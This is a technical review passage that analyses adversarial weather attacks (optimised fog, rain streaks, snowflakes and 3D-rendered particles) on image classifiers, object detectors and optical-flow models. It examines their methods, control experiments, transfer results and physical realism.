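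Kang and colleagues ran the attack for 200 steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They scored each classifier by its total accuracy at six attack sizes, as a percentage of the total for models trained against the same attack. An ordinary ResNet-50, which gets 94.2% of clean images right, scored 15.8 on fog, equivalent to an average accuracy of about 12% across the six sizes. Other classifier designs, also without special training, scored between 14 and 20.

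Kang, Sun and colleagues list the sizes as 128 to 8,192 in their published code, *advex-uar*, but the numbers have no physical unit and nothing connects them to visibility. The researchers stopped increasing the size when even a model trained against the attack fell below 25% accuracy, or when the images began to confuse people. For fog, trained models still reach 64.7% at the largest size, so the images must have begun to confuse people first. Some errors near the largest size may therefore be ones a person would make too, and those don't count as adversarial.

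There is less evidence on random fog. Kang and colleagues show example images on which random fog barely affects the classifier while optimised fog produces a confident wrong answer, but they give no error rate for random fog. Their 2023 revision includes measurements of unoptimised attacks, but only for a core set of eight that no longer includes fog. Averaged over those eight, ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy under the random versions and 1.6% under the optimised ones. They also tested a random search with 1,000 tries per image, which left average accuracy at 74.1%, against 7.2% for the gradient search. Fog may well follow the same pattern, but these figures don't establish it.

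### Perlin-noise fog on satellite images

FogFool, the satellite attack from April 2026, does include a random-fog control. Zhuang and colleagues start from Perlin noise. They place a random direction vector at each node of a grid. For each point inside a grid cell, they take the dot product of each corner's vector with the displacement from that corner, then smoothly blend the four results. They sum six such layers, each with twice the frequency and half the strength of the one before, to get the starting fog mask $C$.

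FogFool's blending formula is the scattering equation with the transmission fixed at $t = 1 - \lambda_b$ for every pixel and the atmospheric light replaced by the whitened mask $(1-\lambda_w)\,C + \lambda_w$. Zhuang and colleagues set the strength $\lambda_b$ to 0.6 and the whiteness $\lambda_w$ to 0.2, so 40% of the ground's light gets through. The optimiser can change the fog's brightness but not its density. Where the mask is zero, the fog has a brightness of 0.2, a dark grey that would be strange for sunlit fog seen from above. The mask also has separate colour channels, so the optimiser can tint the fog, which AdvHaze's shared $A$ prevents.

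The optimiser takes 20 momentum steps, each moving every value in the mask by 1/255, and blurs the mask after each step with a Gaussian filter 0.7 pixels wide. It changes the mask's pixels directly, not the direction vectors, so after the first step the mask is no longer Perlin noise. The 2023 revision by Kang and colleagues includes an attack that optimises the vectors instead, so it can only produce Perlin-type textures.

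Zhuang and colleagues say they set no explicit limit on the size of the perturbation, but their 20 steps of 1/255 impose one. These steps can move the mask at most 20/255 from an equally blurred copy of the starting fog, because blurring never enlarges a deviation. Blending multiplies this by $\lambda_b(1-\lambda_w) = 0.48$, which leaves at most 9.6/255 in the final image, close to the 10/255 that Gao and colleagues allowed their pixel-noise attacks. FogFool therefore amounts to a thick random fog plus a slightly smoothed perturbation about as large as ordinary adversarial noise.

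The tests covered eight classifiers on two collections of aerial and satellite images. UC Merced has 2,100 images in 21 land-use categories, and NWPU-RESISC45 has 30,800 images in 44 categories, excluding "cloud". At $\lambda_b = 0.6$, most classifiers kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy under random, unoptimised fog. But optimised fog fooled them on an average of 96.79% of the UC Merced images and 99.96% of the NWPU images that they had previously classified correctly. Attacks aimed at a specific wrong class succeeded on 97.67% and 99.93%, respectively.

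To measure transfer, Zhuang and colleagues optimised the fog against three classifiers together and tested it on five others. The strongest competing attack on both datasets was TI-FGSM, a noise attack that smooths its gradients so that the noise depends less on exact pixel positions. Success rates are in percent.

| Unseen classifier | UC Merced: FogFool | UC Merced: TI-FGSM | NWPU: FogFool | NWPU: TI-FGSM |
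|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.20 | 19.41 | 74.64 | 48.44 |
| VGG16 | 41.84 | 40.56 | 76.13 | 73.67 |
| ResNet-101 | 56.75 | 61.75 | 89.13 | 86.96 |
| DenseNet-201 | 56.52 | 62.40 | 91.31 | 87.59 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.61 | 68.89 | 87.49 | 84.63 |
| Average | 51.58 | 50.60 | 83.74 | 76.25 |

Much of FogFool's lead comes from AlexNet, the oldest of the five networks. When AlexNet is excluded, FogFool falls behind on UC Merced, at 53% against 58%, and its lead on NWPU shrinks from 7.5 points to about 3.

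Zhuang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the smooth, large-scale structure of fog, which they argue disturbs features that different classifiers share. TI-FGSM's strong results fit that explanation, but they also suggest that smoothness helps with or without fog. Lost contrast could be another cause. The fog reduces the ground's contrast to 40% of its original level, so a perturbation of 9.6/255 has the same relative size in the foggy scene as one of 24/255 in a clear image. The noise attacks were run on clear images. Running them on images already covered in random fog would separate the two explanations.

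Much of FogFool's effect seems to come from fine detail rather than the shape of the fog banks. Fog is smooth, and JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, so an effect that came from the fog's shape should survive it. On UC Merced, compression at quality 50 cut FogFool's success rate against ResNet-50 from 96.62% to 30.1%, barely above the 28.1% that remained for AutoAttack, a strong noise attack. But some of the perturbation is broad enough to survive smoothing. After a different clean-up method, which drops half the pixels and reconstructs a smooth image, FogFool's success rate against DenseNet-121 was 68.3%, compared with 22.8% for AutoAttack.

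The fine detail is also the least physically plausible part. A UC Merced image covers a square of ground about 78 m across, so each pixel spans roughly 35 cm at the classifiers' input size. With a filter 0.7 pixels wide, the last optimisation step can add structure at a scale of about 25 cm, far finer than the fog banks that the Perlin noise imitates.

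## Rain streaks and snowflakes optimised on single images

Rain streaks and snowflakes cover only part of an image, while haze can change every pixel, but optimised streaks and flakes still mislead the targeted classifier almost every time. Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues presented the main rain attack on single images in *It's Raining Cats or Dogs?* (2020) and extended it under a new title in 2022. They call it AdvRain, which is also the name of a separate attack with raindrops on the lens. Kang and colleagues introduced the main snow attack on classifiers in 2019 and described it again, with more tests, in 2023.

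### How the rain generator works

Zhai and colleagues imitate the motion blur of a falling drop by drawing a bright speck many times along a short line.

The generator starts with a black image the size of the photograph and scatters specks over it at random, each with a brightness between 0.7 and 1. It then copies this image $N$ times and shifts each copy slightly farther than the last, all in the same direction, so that the copies trace the drops' paths during the exposure. A small kernel, different for each speck, weights the copies and merges them into a smooth streak. Finally, the generator adds the streaks to the photograph. If $n_p$ is an image containing only speck $p$, and $T_s$ shifts an image by $s$, then

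$$R_p = \sum_{i=0}^{N} k_{p,i}\, T_{i\theta/N}(n_p), \qquad I' = I + \sum_p R_p,$$

where $R_p$ is the streak, $\theta$ is the full shift and the numbers $k_{p,i}$ are the kernel's weights.

The noise determines how much rain there is. Its bound $\varepsilon_n$ limits the share of pixels that hold a speck. The default of 0.005 allows about 450 specks in a 299 by 299 image, the input size of the Inception v3 classifier.

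The translation parameters $\theta$, one horizontal and one vertical shift for the whole image, determine the direction and length of the streaks. The default bound $\varepsilon_\theta$ is 0.2, which is about 30 pixels if the shifts use the usual coordinates, running from −1 to 1 across the image. Zhai and colleagues give the same bound for both shifts, so it allows horizontal rain as readily as vertical rain.

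The kernels determine how bright and smooth each streak is. The default bound $\varepsilon_k$ is 0.3, so a streak can brighten a pixel by up to 0.3, or 77 grey levels, where its copies don't overlap. With all three defaults, vertical streaks could cover about 15% of the image.

The gradients are simple because the generator only adds light. The derivative of a pixel with respect to $k_{p,i}$ is the brightness of the shifted speck at that pixel. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ passes through the shifts, which interpolate between neighbouring pixels and so respond smoothly to small changes. The number of specks has no useful derivative. The noise is a variable in the optimisation problem, but the algorithm in the 2020 version updates only $\theta$ and the kernels.

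Most of the optimiser's freedom therefore lies in the brightness. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ sums contributions from every streak, many of which cancel, as they do for uniform haze. The kernel gradients avoid this cancellation because each streak has a separate weight for each point along its length. The optimiser can brighten one end of a streak, dim the other, and change the next streak differently. At the default settings, this is close to a pixel-noise attack confined to the area under the streaks.

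### Optimised rain against classifiers

Zhai and colleagues tested the attack on the 1,000 NIPS 2017 images, of which Inception v3 misclassifies 0.5% without rain. At the lighter of their two settings, ordinary rain fooled Inception v3 on 39.3% of images and optimised rain on 81.5%, a difference of 42 percentage points. At the heavier setting, the rates were 45.5% and 98.6%, a difference of 53 points.

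About four fifths of this gain doesn't transfer to Inception v4, even though it belongs to the same family as Inception v3. On Inception v4, optimisation raises the success rate of the heavier rain by only 11 points, from 43.2% to 54.3%. Both rates include images that the classifier gets wrong without rain, but these don't affect the difference.

Rain looks more impressive when compared with pixel noise. All three attacks below were optimised against Inception v3. The rain attack uses the update steps of MI-FGSM, a noise attack, and DIM is a variant designed to transfer to other models. The figures are success rates in percent.

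| Classifier | Optimised rain | MI-FGSM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (attacked) | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| Inception v4 | 54.3 | 47.1 | 73.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.1 | 46.4 | 67.8 |
| Xception | 62.5 | 47.7 | 71.6 |

Rain beats MI-FGSM on all three unseen classifiers, but rain does damage even before it is optimised, whereas random pixel noise does very little. Kang and colleagues found that an unoptimised version of their pixel-noise attack lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 75.2% to 74.1%. Their noise was weaker than MI-FGSM's usual setting, but the contrast with rain is still large. Optimisation probably accounts for most of the 47.1% that MI-FGSM achieves on Inception v4, compared with about 11 of rain's 54.3 points.

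The 11 points are uncertain because the ordinary rain came from a different source. A better control would take almost no extra work. The attack's first iteration renders rain with the unoptimised starting values of $\theta$ and the kernels, so recording the classifier's predictions at that point would give the error rate for random weather from the same generator.

Existing rain-removal software undoes much of the attack. In the 2020 version, Zhai and colleagues cleaned the optimised images with two such methods, and the success rate against Inception v3 fell from 98.6% to 33.2% with one and 28.8% with the other. Both rates are lower than the 45.5% for uncleaned ordinary rain. However, the attack was not optimised to survive cleaning, and one that took the software into account might do better. Their later work trains rain-removal software on optimised rain as a defence.

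### What happens when the bounds change

Zhai and colleagues also varied each bound while keeping the other two at their defaults. The table gives the percent success rate against Inception v3, with the defaults in bold.

| Bound on number of specks | Success | Bound on streak length | Success | Bound on brightness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 81.5 | 0.01 | 85.4 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
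| 0.0025 | 90.3 | 0.05 | 92.2 | 0.1 | 89.8 |
| **0.005** | 98.6 | 0.1 | 96.0 | 0.2 | 94.7 |
| 0.0075 | 99.4 | **0.2** | 98.6 | **0.3** | 98.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 0.3 | 99.2 | 0.4 | 99.7 |
| 0.02 | 99.9 | 0.4 | 9.5 (probably a misprint) | 0.5 | 99.9 |

Attack success rises as each bound increases, then levels off. Zhai and colleagues chose their defaults near the point where larger values add little success and make the rain look worse.

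At the low end of the table, a length bound of 0.01 allows a shift of about 1.5 pixels, so the "streaks" are dots, yet the attack still succeeds on 85.4% of images. Streak shape evidently contributes little, and the attack's success comes mostly from bright dots of adjustable strength. This fits how the generator's degrees of freedom are distributed. It also makes the attack harder to interpret as a test of rain, since the streak shape that makes the picture look like rain is largely unnecessary.

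Tight limits on the amount of rain don't stop the attack either. With speck density capped at 0.001, an image holds only about 90 specks, yet four images in five still fool the classifier. However, the table doesn't include random rain at each setting for comparison, so it's unclear how much of each rise comes from optimisation and how much from the extra rain. The density limits also don't correspond to particular rainfall rates in millimetres per hour, because the conversion would depend on the camera, the exposure and the distances of the drops.

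### Optimised rain against object detectors

An object detector has to draw a box around each object, so the attack needs a different loss. Zhai and colleagues choose false targets, such as wrong labels, boxes or confidence scores, and adjust the rain to bring the detector's output closer to them. They combine the rain with RAP, a pixel-noise attack on the part of a detector that proposes where objects might be.

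They optimised the rain against Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, with the image network VGG16 as its base. They then tested the same images on four other Faster R-CNN detectors with different base networks. Scores are in mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. These are the results on the street scenes of KITTI:

| Base network | Clean | Optimised rain | RAP noise |
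|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (attacked) | 74.6 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| MobileNet | 72.3 | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.4 | 18.2 | 23.9 |

On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the attacked detector's score fell from 43.8 to 2.2. Transfer was weaker there, and the ResNet-101 detector's score fell by half, from 55.0 on clean images to 27.5.

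Transfer on KITTI looks far stronger than it did for classifiers, but Zhai and colleagues ran no random-rain control on detectors, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from optimisation. RAP, which adds noise but no rain, transfers nearly as well, so much of the effect probably comes from something the five detectors share. An obvious candidate is the Faster R-CNN design, including the box-proposal stage that RAP attacks. A detector with a different design would be a much stricter test of transfer.

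The gap in the evidence is unfortunate because KITTI is the most suitable of the three datasets for testing rain, as all its images show outdoor scenes from a car. The classification photographs, which do have a control, include many things that nobody would see through rain, such as kitchen equipment.

The same rain-removal methods raised the attacked detector's KITTI score from 5.6 to 56.4 and 61.0, recovering most of the drop from 74.6. Real rain would be harder to remove than streaks digitally added to a clear image, so a detector in a real car might not recover as much.

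### The Snow attack

Kang and colleagues based their Snow attack on an existing test that adds random snow to photographs. The attack scatters flakes at random positions. In the 2019 version, the optimiser then adjusts the flakes' intensity and the direction they fall to make the classifier choose a wrong class.

Ordinary snow effects are hard to optimise because they usually start with random noise and set everything below a threshold to zero, leaving a few bright flakes on an empty background. A point below the threshold stays at zero when its value changes slightly, so its gradient is also zero. The exponential distribution probably matters because it produces a similar picture without a threshold, and even faint flakes keep a usable gradient. If flake intensities have mean $m$, the share of flakes brighter than $c$ is $e^{-c/m}$, so most flakes are faint and only about one in twenty is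 more than three times as bright as the average.

The 2023 version has a simpler mechanism. The program fills a grid mostly with zeros, and each non-zero entry represents one flake. It then convolves the grid with a filter, which turns each of these entries into a blurred flake. The optimiser changes only the non-zero entries. The convolution is linear, so a flake's brightness is proportional to its entry and the derivatives are constants.

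Each rain weight has its own upper limit, whereas the snow has one limit for all the flakes together, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ holds the flake intensities. The optimiser can therefore use many faint flakes or a few bright ones. At the medium setting $\epsilon$ is 15, which would allow 225 flakes with an intensity of 1 or 900 with an intensity of 0.5, since both give a norm of 15.

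The flakes in the 2019 examples become fainter during optimisation. The loss doesn't reward faint snow, so dimming the flakes must help the attack. This is probably because a random flake is as likely to land where extra brightness helps the classifier as where it harms it, and the optimiser dims the ones that help. A few example images can't establish how general this is, but they show that heavier snow is not always worse for a classifier. A test that only increases the amount of random snow would miss the more harmful light snow.

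### How well optimised snow transfers

In the 2023 version, Kang and colleagues compared optimised with unoptimised snow, a comparison missing from the detector experiments with rain. They used 1,000 images and four classifiers, and optimised the snow against each classifier in turn. The figures here are accuracies in percent, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Classifier | Clean | Random snow | Snow optimised against it | Snow optimised against the others |
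|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 29–38 |
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 78.6 | 0.8 | 44–56 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 81.4 | 0.6 | 64–65 |
| Swin-small, trained against pixel noise | 71.1 | 71.7 | 3.4 | 45–48 |

Random snow has almost no effect, while snow optimised against one model does much more damage even when transferred to another. ResNet-50 loses 37 to 46 points to transferred snow, and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny loses 16 to 18. Inception v4 lost 11 points to transferred rain, but the classifiers and images differ too much for a direct comparison.

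The random snow used as a control is the attack's random starting point, and it may be lighter than the optimised snow. If optimisation increased the total amount of snow in these runs, some of the damage would come from the extra snow. The 2019 examples suggest the opposite, but Kang and colleagues changed the generator between the two versions. Comparing the total brightness of the flakes before and after optimisation would show whether the amount increased.

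Human raters chose the correct label for 90.0% of the images with optimised snow and 95.4% of the clean images. They marked 3.2% of the snowy images and 4.2% of the clean ones as corrupted or ambiguous. Because people can still recognise what most of the snowy images show, most of the classifiers' errors count as adversarial. The raters did not judge whether the snow looks real.

Newer classifiers do only a little better. On the full ImageNet validation set, at the medium setting, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 0.1% accuracy under optimised snow. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a much stronger model with 87.3% clean accuracy, kept 4.0%. The large version of DINOv2, trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, kept 14.2%, but that figure may overstate its robustness. On pixel noise, the ordinary gradient attack left the same model with about 15% accuracy, and a stronger attack reduced it to zero. The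 snow optimiser may similarly have got stuck before finding the most damaging snow.

Training against pixel noise helped more than scale did. A ConvNeXt-base model trained this way was 30.2% accurate under optimised snow, although its clean accuracy was only 76.1% and it had not been trained on optimised snow. This suggests that the snow exploits much the same sensitivity as pixel noise, as the dot-like rain also suggested. To learn about snow in particular, a tester would have to constrain the flakes much more tightly.

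### What a single image leaves out

Both attacks draw weather on an image without using a depth map, so every streak or flake appears in front of the scene, and none can pass behind a lamp post or a parked car. A drop's appearance also depends on its distance from the camera, but the rain generator gives every streak the same length and direction.

A 2 mm raindrop falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it travels about 6.5 cm during a 1/100-second exposure. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view and the image is 299 pixels high, the drop must be about 55 cm from the lens to leave a 30-pixel streak. At 5 m, its streak would be about 3 pixels long and a tenth of a pixel wide, too thin to see clearly. An image with 450 streaks of 30 pixels therefore shows a thin layer of drops about half a metre from the camera and no rain beyond it. Real rain would have a few long streaks, many short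 ones and a fog-like veil, which Zhai and colleagues leave to future work along with the effect of lighting. Volunteers in their rating study still found the rain about as realistic as physics-based rain, so viewers may easily miss these errors.

Giving each drop an independent brightness is harder to defend. A raindrop gathers light from a very wide angle, so two drops side by side receive nearly the same light. If one looks much brighter, it is usually because its size or distance differs, which would also change the width and length of its streak. The optimiser, however, can change the brightness alone. Real streaks are not perfectly even, because drops wobble as they fall, but the wobble does not depend on which pixels a classifier is sensitive to. The Snow attack also gives each flake an independent intensity.

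A natural plausibility constraint would be to calculate each particle's brightness from its size, its distance and the light in the scene, and let the optimiser change only those three inputs. Neither study tests this. The constraint would leave the optimiser far fewer ways to produce a harmful pattern, and the success rate might fall sharply, as it did when Gao and colleagues replaced uneven haze with uniform haze.

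A still image also can't show whether an error would last. At 30 frames per second, the drop half a metre away falls 22 cm between frames and crosses the field of view in about three frames. By then new drops have replaced the whole optimised pattern. Rain that makes a detector fail in one frame may have no effect in the next, and a system that tracks objects over time could tolerate the brief error. The renderer can test whether errors last only if it gives each particle a position in the scene and moves it consistently from frame to frame, as Schmalfuss and colleagues require.

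## How snow, rain and fog are placed in a moving 3D scene

Schmalfuss and colleagues built a renderer that moves particles consistently across two consecutive frames. Their 2022 version drew only snow, and the 2023 version added rain, fog and fire sparks. They use it against models that estimate optical flow, the movement of every pixel between two frames. These models compare the frames, so weather that jumped at random between them would be a poor test.

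### Creating the particles

The renderer needs the two frames, a depth map and camera pose (position and orientation) for each, and a projection matrix $P$, which converts a 3D point into a pixel position.

The program draws random points in a 3D box, discarding any that would be invisible in both frames, until it has enough particles. It gives each particle a motion vector $m$ and a template $B$, which is a small grey picture of a flake or a puff of fog. It picks the template at random from a library and rotates it by a random angle. The template is flat and always faces the camera.

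It then adapts the template to the particle's distance by scaling it by the inverse of the depth, setting an opacity $\theta$, and blurring it with a disk to imitate an out-of-focus lens. The papers call $\theta$ transparency, although a larger value makes the particle more opaque. For snow and rain, the opacity peaks at a depth of 2 and fades on either side, so a particle right in front of the lens doesn't block the view.

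Schmalfuss and colleagues give the main settings in their supplement. Distances are in the units of the scene.

| Setting | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 3,000 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Largest template, in pixels | 71 | 51 | 451 |
| Fall between frames | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Random spread in motion | none | 10% in speed, 4° in direction | none |
| Copies for motion blur | none | 20 | none |
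| Blending | additive | additive | alpha |

### Drawing them in both frames

The renderer draws each raindrop as a streak by replacing its particle with $K = 20$ copies, spaced evenly along part of its motion vector, and dividing the opacity by $K$. Rendering takes about $K$ times as long, because 3,000 drops become 60,000 templates.

The next step is to find where each particle appears in the two images:

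$$p_1^I = P(p_1 + \delta_1), \qquad p_2^I = P\big(T_{\mathrm{rel}}(p_1 + \delta_1) + m + \delta_2\big), \qquad T_{\mathrm{rel}} = T_2 T_1^{-1}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the particle's starting position relative to the first camera. The transform $T_{\mathrm{rel}}$, computed from the two poses $T_1$ and $T_2$, converts it to a position relative to the second camera. The offsets $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ start at zero, and the optimiser then adjusts them. Changing $\delta_1$ moves the particle in both frames, while changing $\delta_2$ moves it only in the second frame and so alters its motion.

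For a stationary camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a distance $x$ parallel to the image plane at depth $d$ spans $1000\,x/d$ pixels. A snowflake that falls 0.2 units therefore moves 100 pixels at depth 2 and 10 pixels at depth 20. For a raindrop that falls the same distance, the blur covers 15% of the fall, so its streak is 15 pixels long at depth 2 and 1.5 pixels long at depth 20. In the single-image rain of Zhai and colleagues, every streak had the same length.

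A projected centre rarely lands exactly on a pixel, so the renderer uses bilinear interpolation to share the template's brightness among the surrounding pixels. In one dimension, if the template sits a fraction $s$ of a pixel to the right of the grid, pixel $k$ receives $(1-s)B_k + s B_{k-1}$. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $B_{k-1} - B_k$, the difference between neighbouring template values. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the flake's 3D position is this difference multiplied by 500 pixels per unit at depth 2, or by 50 at depth 20.

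This gradient depends only on pixels at or next to the flake's current position. It can show that moving the flake by a pixel would help the attack, but not that a spot across the image would be more harmful. The optimiser therefore makes small changes to the flakes' positions and doesn't rearrange the snowfall.

### Hiding flakes behind objects

To hide a flake that passes behind an object, the renderer multiplies the template by a visibility

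$$V = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(d - D)}},$$

where $d$ is the depth of the flake and $D$ is the depth of the scene at that pixel. Visibility is close to 1 when the flake is well in front of the surface, exactly one half at the surface, and close to 0 behind it. The calculation runs separately for each pixel, so the edge of a lamp post can cut a flake in two.

The sharpness $\beta$ determines how abruptly the flake vanishes. Schmalfuss and colleagues use 250 for plain rendering and 30 when they need gradients. The derivative with respect to the flake's depth is $-\beta V(1-V)$. For a flake 0.05 units in front of a surface, $\beta = 250$ gives an exponent of $-12.5$, and $\beta = 30$ gives $-1.5$:

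| Sharpness $\beta$ | Visibility 0.05 in front | Size of gradient there | Visibility 0.05 behind | Distance over which visibility falls from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.999996 | 0.0009 | 0.000004 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

With the sharp setting, the flake is fully visible and its gradient is practically zero, so the optimiser gets no signal that a slightly larger depth would hide the flake. Moving the flake back by 0.01 with the soft setting lowers its visibility by about 0.05, a large enough change for the optimiser to use.

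Soft edges make the picture less accurate. At $\beta = 30$ the flake in front of the surface looks faint, and a flake 0.05 units behind a solid wall still shows through at 18% strength. An optimiser could exploit flakes that show through walls, which no camera would record. Anyone who optimises with soft edges should therefore render the final weather again with sharp ones before measuring the model's error.

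In the published code, the differentiable depth check is off by default, and of the attack commands that Schmalfuss and colleagues provide, only the one for fog turns it on. The snow, rain and spark attacks still hide particles behind objects, but without a gradient for the hiding. This probably matters little, because most small particles aren't close to any surface. A puff of fog, however, can be up to 451 pixels wide and overlap many surfaces at different depths, and a sharp cutoff would leave a hard line wherever the flat puff met a wall.

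### Blending the colours

Finally, the renderer combines the particles with the photograph. For one colour channel, let $a_j = \theta_j V_j B_j$ be the share of a pixel that particle $j$ covers, and let $\gamma_j$ be the particle's brightness. There are two ways to blend:

$$I'_{\text{add}} = I + \sum_j a_j\gamma_j, \qquad I'_{\text{alpha}} = I\Big(1 - \sum_j a_j\Big) + \sum_j a_j\gamma_j.$$

Additive blending treats each particle as a small light, so it can't darken a pixel, although a real snowflake often looks dark against a bright sky. It can also push a pixel above the image's maximum brightness of 1. For example, a white flake with a coverage of 0.75 in front of a sky of brightness 0.6 gives 1.35.

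Alpha blending lets a particle block what lies behind it. The derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $\gamma_j - I$, the same form as in the haze equation, so a flake that matches its background has no effect. Renderers usually blend transparent layers by sorting them by depth and applying them from back to front. Schmalfuss and colleagues use a sum devised by the games programmer Houman Meshkin, which needs no sorting, so that they can process all particles in parallel.

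The sum gives wrong colours when particles with high coverage overlap. Suppose two grey flakes of brightness 0.5, each with a coverage of 0.6, lie over a white sky of brightness 1. The sky's weight is $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, and the pixel's brightness is $-0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4$, darker than either the flakes or the sky. Sorted blending would give the sky a weight of $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and the pixel a brightness of 0.58. The negative weight also means that brighter parts of the sky make the pixel darker. McGuire and Bavoil (2013), in *Weighted Blended Order-Independent Transparency*, find Meshkin's sum close to sorted blending when opacity is low and the colours are similar, but warn that at high opacity it can produce colours outside the range of the surfaces and the background.

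Schmalfuss and colleagues don't mention clamping in the paper, the supplement or the instructions for the code. Clamping the finished pixel to the range from 0 to 1 would stop additive snow from overshooting, though a clamped pixel passes no gradient back. It wouldn't fix the example above, because 0.4 is already in that range, so the background's weight needs a lower limit.

A better formula existed ten years before the 2023 attack. McGuire and Bavoil propose

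$$I' = \frac{\sum_j a_j\gamma_j}{\sum_j a_j}\Big(1 - \prod_j(1-a_j)\Big) + I\prod_j(1-a_j).$$

The background's weight is now a product of numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't be negative, and it equals the weight from sorted blending. The formula needs no sorting, and its derivatives are simple wherever at least one particle covers the pixel. In the example, it gives the correct value, 0.58.

The defect doesn't affect the main snow and rain attacks, which use additive blending. It could affect the experiments with grey flakes, in which Schmalfuss and colleagues compared the effect of different parameters. For fog, the supplement lists alpha blending, but the published command uses additive blending. Even with alpha blending, the defect should rarely affect fog. If the renderer multiplies fog's two opacity settings, 0.3 and 0.25, each puff covers at most 7.5% of a pixel, and 14 puffs would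 have to overlap at full strength before the weight became negative.

### What the optimiser may change

The optimiser can change each particle's offsets $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, its colour and its opacity. The starting position, the motion vector, the template and the number of particles stay fixed. For fog, $\delta_2$ also stays fixed at zero so that the puffs remain still in the scene. Schmalfuss and colleagues also kept the colour fixed in their 2022 snow attack.

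Colour and opacity have to stay between 0 and 1. Instead of clipping them, the attack replaces each value $\xi$ with an unbounded variable $\eta$ and optimises that:

$$\eta = \operatorname{atanh}(2\xi - 1), \qquad \xi = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tanh\eta).$$

Any value of $\eta$ maps back to a legal $\xi$. But the transform limits each particle separately, so it doesn't prevent the overlaps that cause negative weights. It also makes extreme values hard to change, because the slope $d\xi/d\eta = 2\xi(1-\xi)$ is 0.5 for mid-grey but only about 0.02 at a brightness of 0.99. Pure white corresponds to an infinite $\eta$, so an implementation must start white snow slightly below it, where the slope is almost zero and the optimiser can barely change the colour.

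The attack minimises the loss

$$L = \mathrm{AEE}(\check f, f^T) + \sum_{t=1,2}\frac{\alpha_t}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\|\delta_t^{\,j}\|^2}{d_t^{\,j}}.$$

The average endpoint error (AEE) is the mean distance in pixels between two optical flow fields. Here, these are the model's estimate $\check f$ on the weathered frames and the attacker's target $f^T$, which is zero motion everywhere. The remaining term, the plausibility constraint, penalises displacing the $N$ particles. Both weights $\alpha_t$ are 1,000.

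Dividing the squared displacement by the depth $d$ lowers the penalty for moving distant particles, because a given displacement looks smaller in the image when the particle is farther away. Schmalfuss and colleagues say they want offsets to look similar in the image at all depths, but dividing by $d$ only partly achieves this. Shifting a particle by one pixel requires a displacement proportional to $d$, so the penalty for that shift still grows in proportion to $d$ and is ten times as large at depth 20 as at depth 2. Dividing by $d^2$ would make the penalties equal.

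The size and number of the steps seem to limit how far the particles move more than the penalty does. The attack takes 750 steps with Adam, an optimiser that usually moves each variable by no more than about the learning rate per step. At the main attacks' learning rate of 0.00001, a flake can move only about 0.0075 units along each axis, or just under 4 pixels at depth 2 in the example camera. If every flake were at depth 2 and moved that far along all three axes, the penalty for one of the two offsets would be about 0.08 pixels, while the model's estimate typically starts more than 10 pixels from the target. Such small movements fit the observation by Schmalfuss and colleagues that optimised flakes hardly differ in position from random ones. A longer run or a larger learning rate might make the snow look much less natural under the same penalty.

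The same limit applies to colour and opacity. A change of 0.0075 in $\eta$ changes brightness by at most 0.004, about one grey level out of 255. The main attacks optimise all four kinds of parameter but change little except the positions. This may explain why optimising everything together did little more damage than optimising the positions alone. When Schmalfuss and colleagues optimised colour and opacity without the positions, they used a learning rate 100 times larger.

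### Physical shortcuts

Every randomly generated snowflake has the same motion vector, which assumes identical flakes and perfectly steady air. The optimiser then gives each flake its own offsets, with nothing to make neighbours move alike. Real flakes a few centimetres apart drift in nearly the same wind, though each also flutters a little. Only $\delta_2$, which changes a flake's motion, conflicts with this, because $\delta_1$ changes only its starting position. At 0.0075 units along each axis, $\delta_2$ is about 4% of the 0.2-unit fall, a deviation that fluttering could plausibly cause in one flake. But real snowfall would not produce 3,000 such deviations all chosen to suit one model.

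A stricter attack could optimise a wind field, setting the wind at the nodes of a coarse grid and interpolating between them to move each flake. A grid with five nodes along each axis has 375 adjustable numbers, compared with 9,000 in the $\delta_2$ offsets of 3,000 flakes. Interpolation is differentiable, so the rest of the renderer could stay as it is. Comparing the damage from the two attacks would show how much of the effect depends on flakes moving independently.

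As the projection equation is written, the renderer adds $m$ after converting to the second camera's coordinates, so snow and rain fall towards the bottom of the picture rather than towards the ground. The error is small for a camera on a car, which stays nearly level, but a steeply tilted film camera would record snow falling in the wrong direction. The renderer also uses the same fall speed for snow and rain. Real raindrops fall several times faster than snowflakes, so the speed must be quite wrong for at least one of them.

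Templates may be the wrong size when the camera moves fast. The program scales each template when it creates the particle, and the papers describe no later adjustment. A car at 50 km/h travels about 46 cm between frames at 30 frames per second. A flake that was 1 m ahead is 54 cm away in the next frame and should look nearly twice as large.

Tremblay and colleagues can set a rainfall rate from 5 to more than 200 mm per hour, but Schmalfuss and colleagues set a number of particles for each pair of frames, whatever the size of the scene. That number doesn't measure how hard it is snowing or raining, because the same setting could produce a few scattered flakes in a landscape and a blizzard in an alley. If 3,000 flakes fill the visible space evenly out to depth 100, only one in a thousand, or 3 flakes, lies within depth 10. In a scene that ends at depth 10, all 3,000 do.

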